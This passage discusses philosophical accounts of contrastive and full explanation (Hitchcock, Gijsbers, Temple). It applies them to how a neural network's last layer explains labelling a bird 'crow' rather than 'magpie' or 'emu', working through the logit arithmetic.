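Hitchcock's assumption simplifies the question by letting us ignore part of the complete answer. Gijsbers used this idea in 2018 to reconcile the two sides. On his view, a full explanation of an event includes everything that made a difference to it, and a contrastive explanation is a part of that. We can start with the full explanation and use foils to pick out parts, or start with contrastive explanations and add more until we have covered every contrast.

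Gijsbers argues that nobody ever gives a full explanation. Suppose someone sees a colleague fall past a third-floor window and asks why. The answer that he was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier, together with the laws of motion, gives sufficient causes but leaves the person just as puzzled. To answer every possible contrast, we would need the whole causal history. Contrastive questions don't have complete answers either, since we can always ask about further causes that made the difference. Both sides therefore have to accept partial answers as explanations, and Gijsbers concludes that they disagree only about how to use the word "explanation". Shan's survey of the debate, *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes such a view as a third, "compatibilist" position.

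Gijsbers leaves open whether a very narrow kind of question, which names a contrast in the cause as well as in the effect, can have a complete answer. Some questions of this kind about a network's last layer do. If we ask how a black-belly activation of 1.5 rather than 0 gave crow a lead over magpie of 4.5 rather than 0, the complete answer is that the network multiplied 1.5 by 3, the difference between the activation's weights for crow and magpie.

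The last layer also gives a full explanation of the label that is short enough to write down. A network that outputs its top class outputs "crow" exactly when crow scores higher than both magpie and emu. Crow beat magpie by 4.5, all from the black belly, and emu by 5, with 2 from the feathers and 3 from the black belly. With a thousand classes, there would be 999 such differences to explain. This explanation covers only the last layer, and a full explanation in Gijsbers's sense would also cover the earlier layers, the photo and the training.

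Temple wanted to explain "crow rather than magpie" by explaining "crow" and "not magpie". His proposal works better in reverse for this design, where explaining "crow" consists in explaining "crow rather than magpie" and "crow rather than emu".

We can also go in Hitchcock's direction. We can start with the probabilities of all three classes, assume "crow or magpie", and recover the lead of 4.5, just as we can recover crow's probability from the two leads. But we can't start from crow's logit of 7, because adding the same constant to every logit changes it without affecting the output. Wang and Wang also showed that explaining crow's probability already involves a weighted contrast with the other classes. Eriksson and colleagues considered this proof the main value of Wang and Wang's work.

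The order reverses when a network scores its labels independently, because we can then answer "why crow?" completely at the last layer without mentioning any other label. To explain "crow rather than magpie", we have to combine that answer with the corresponding one for magpie and remove what they share.
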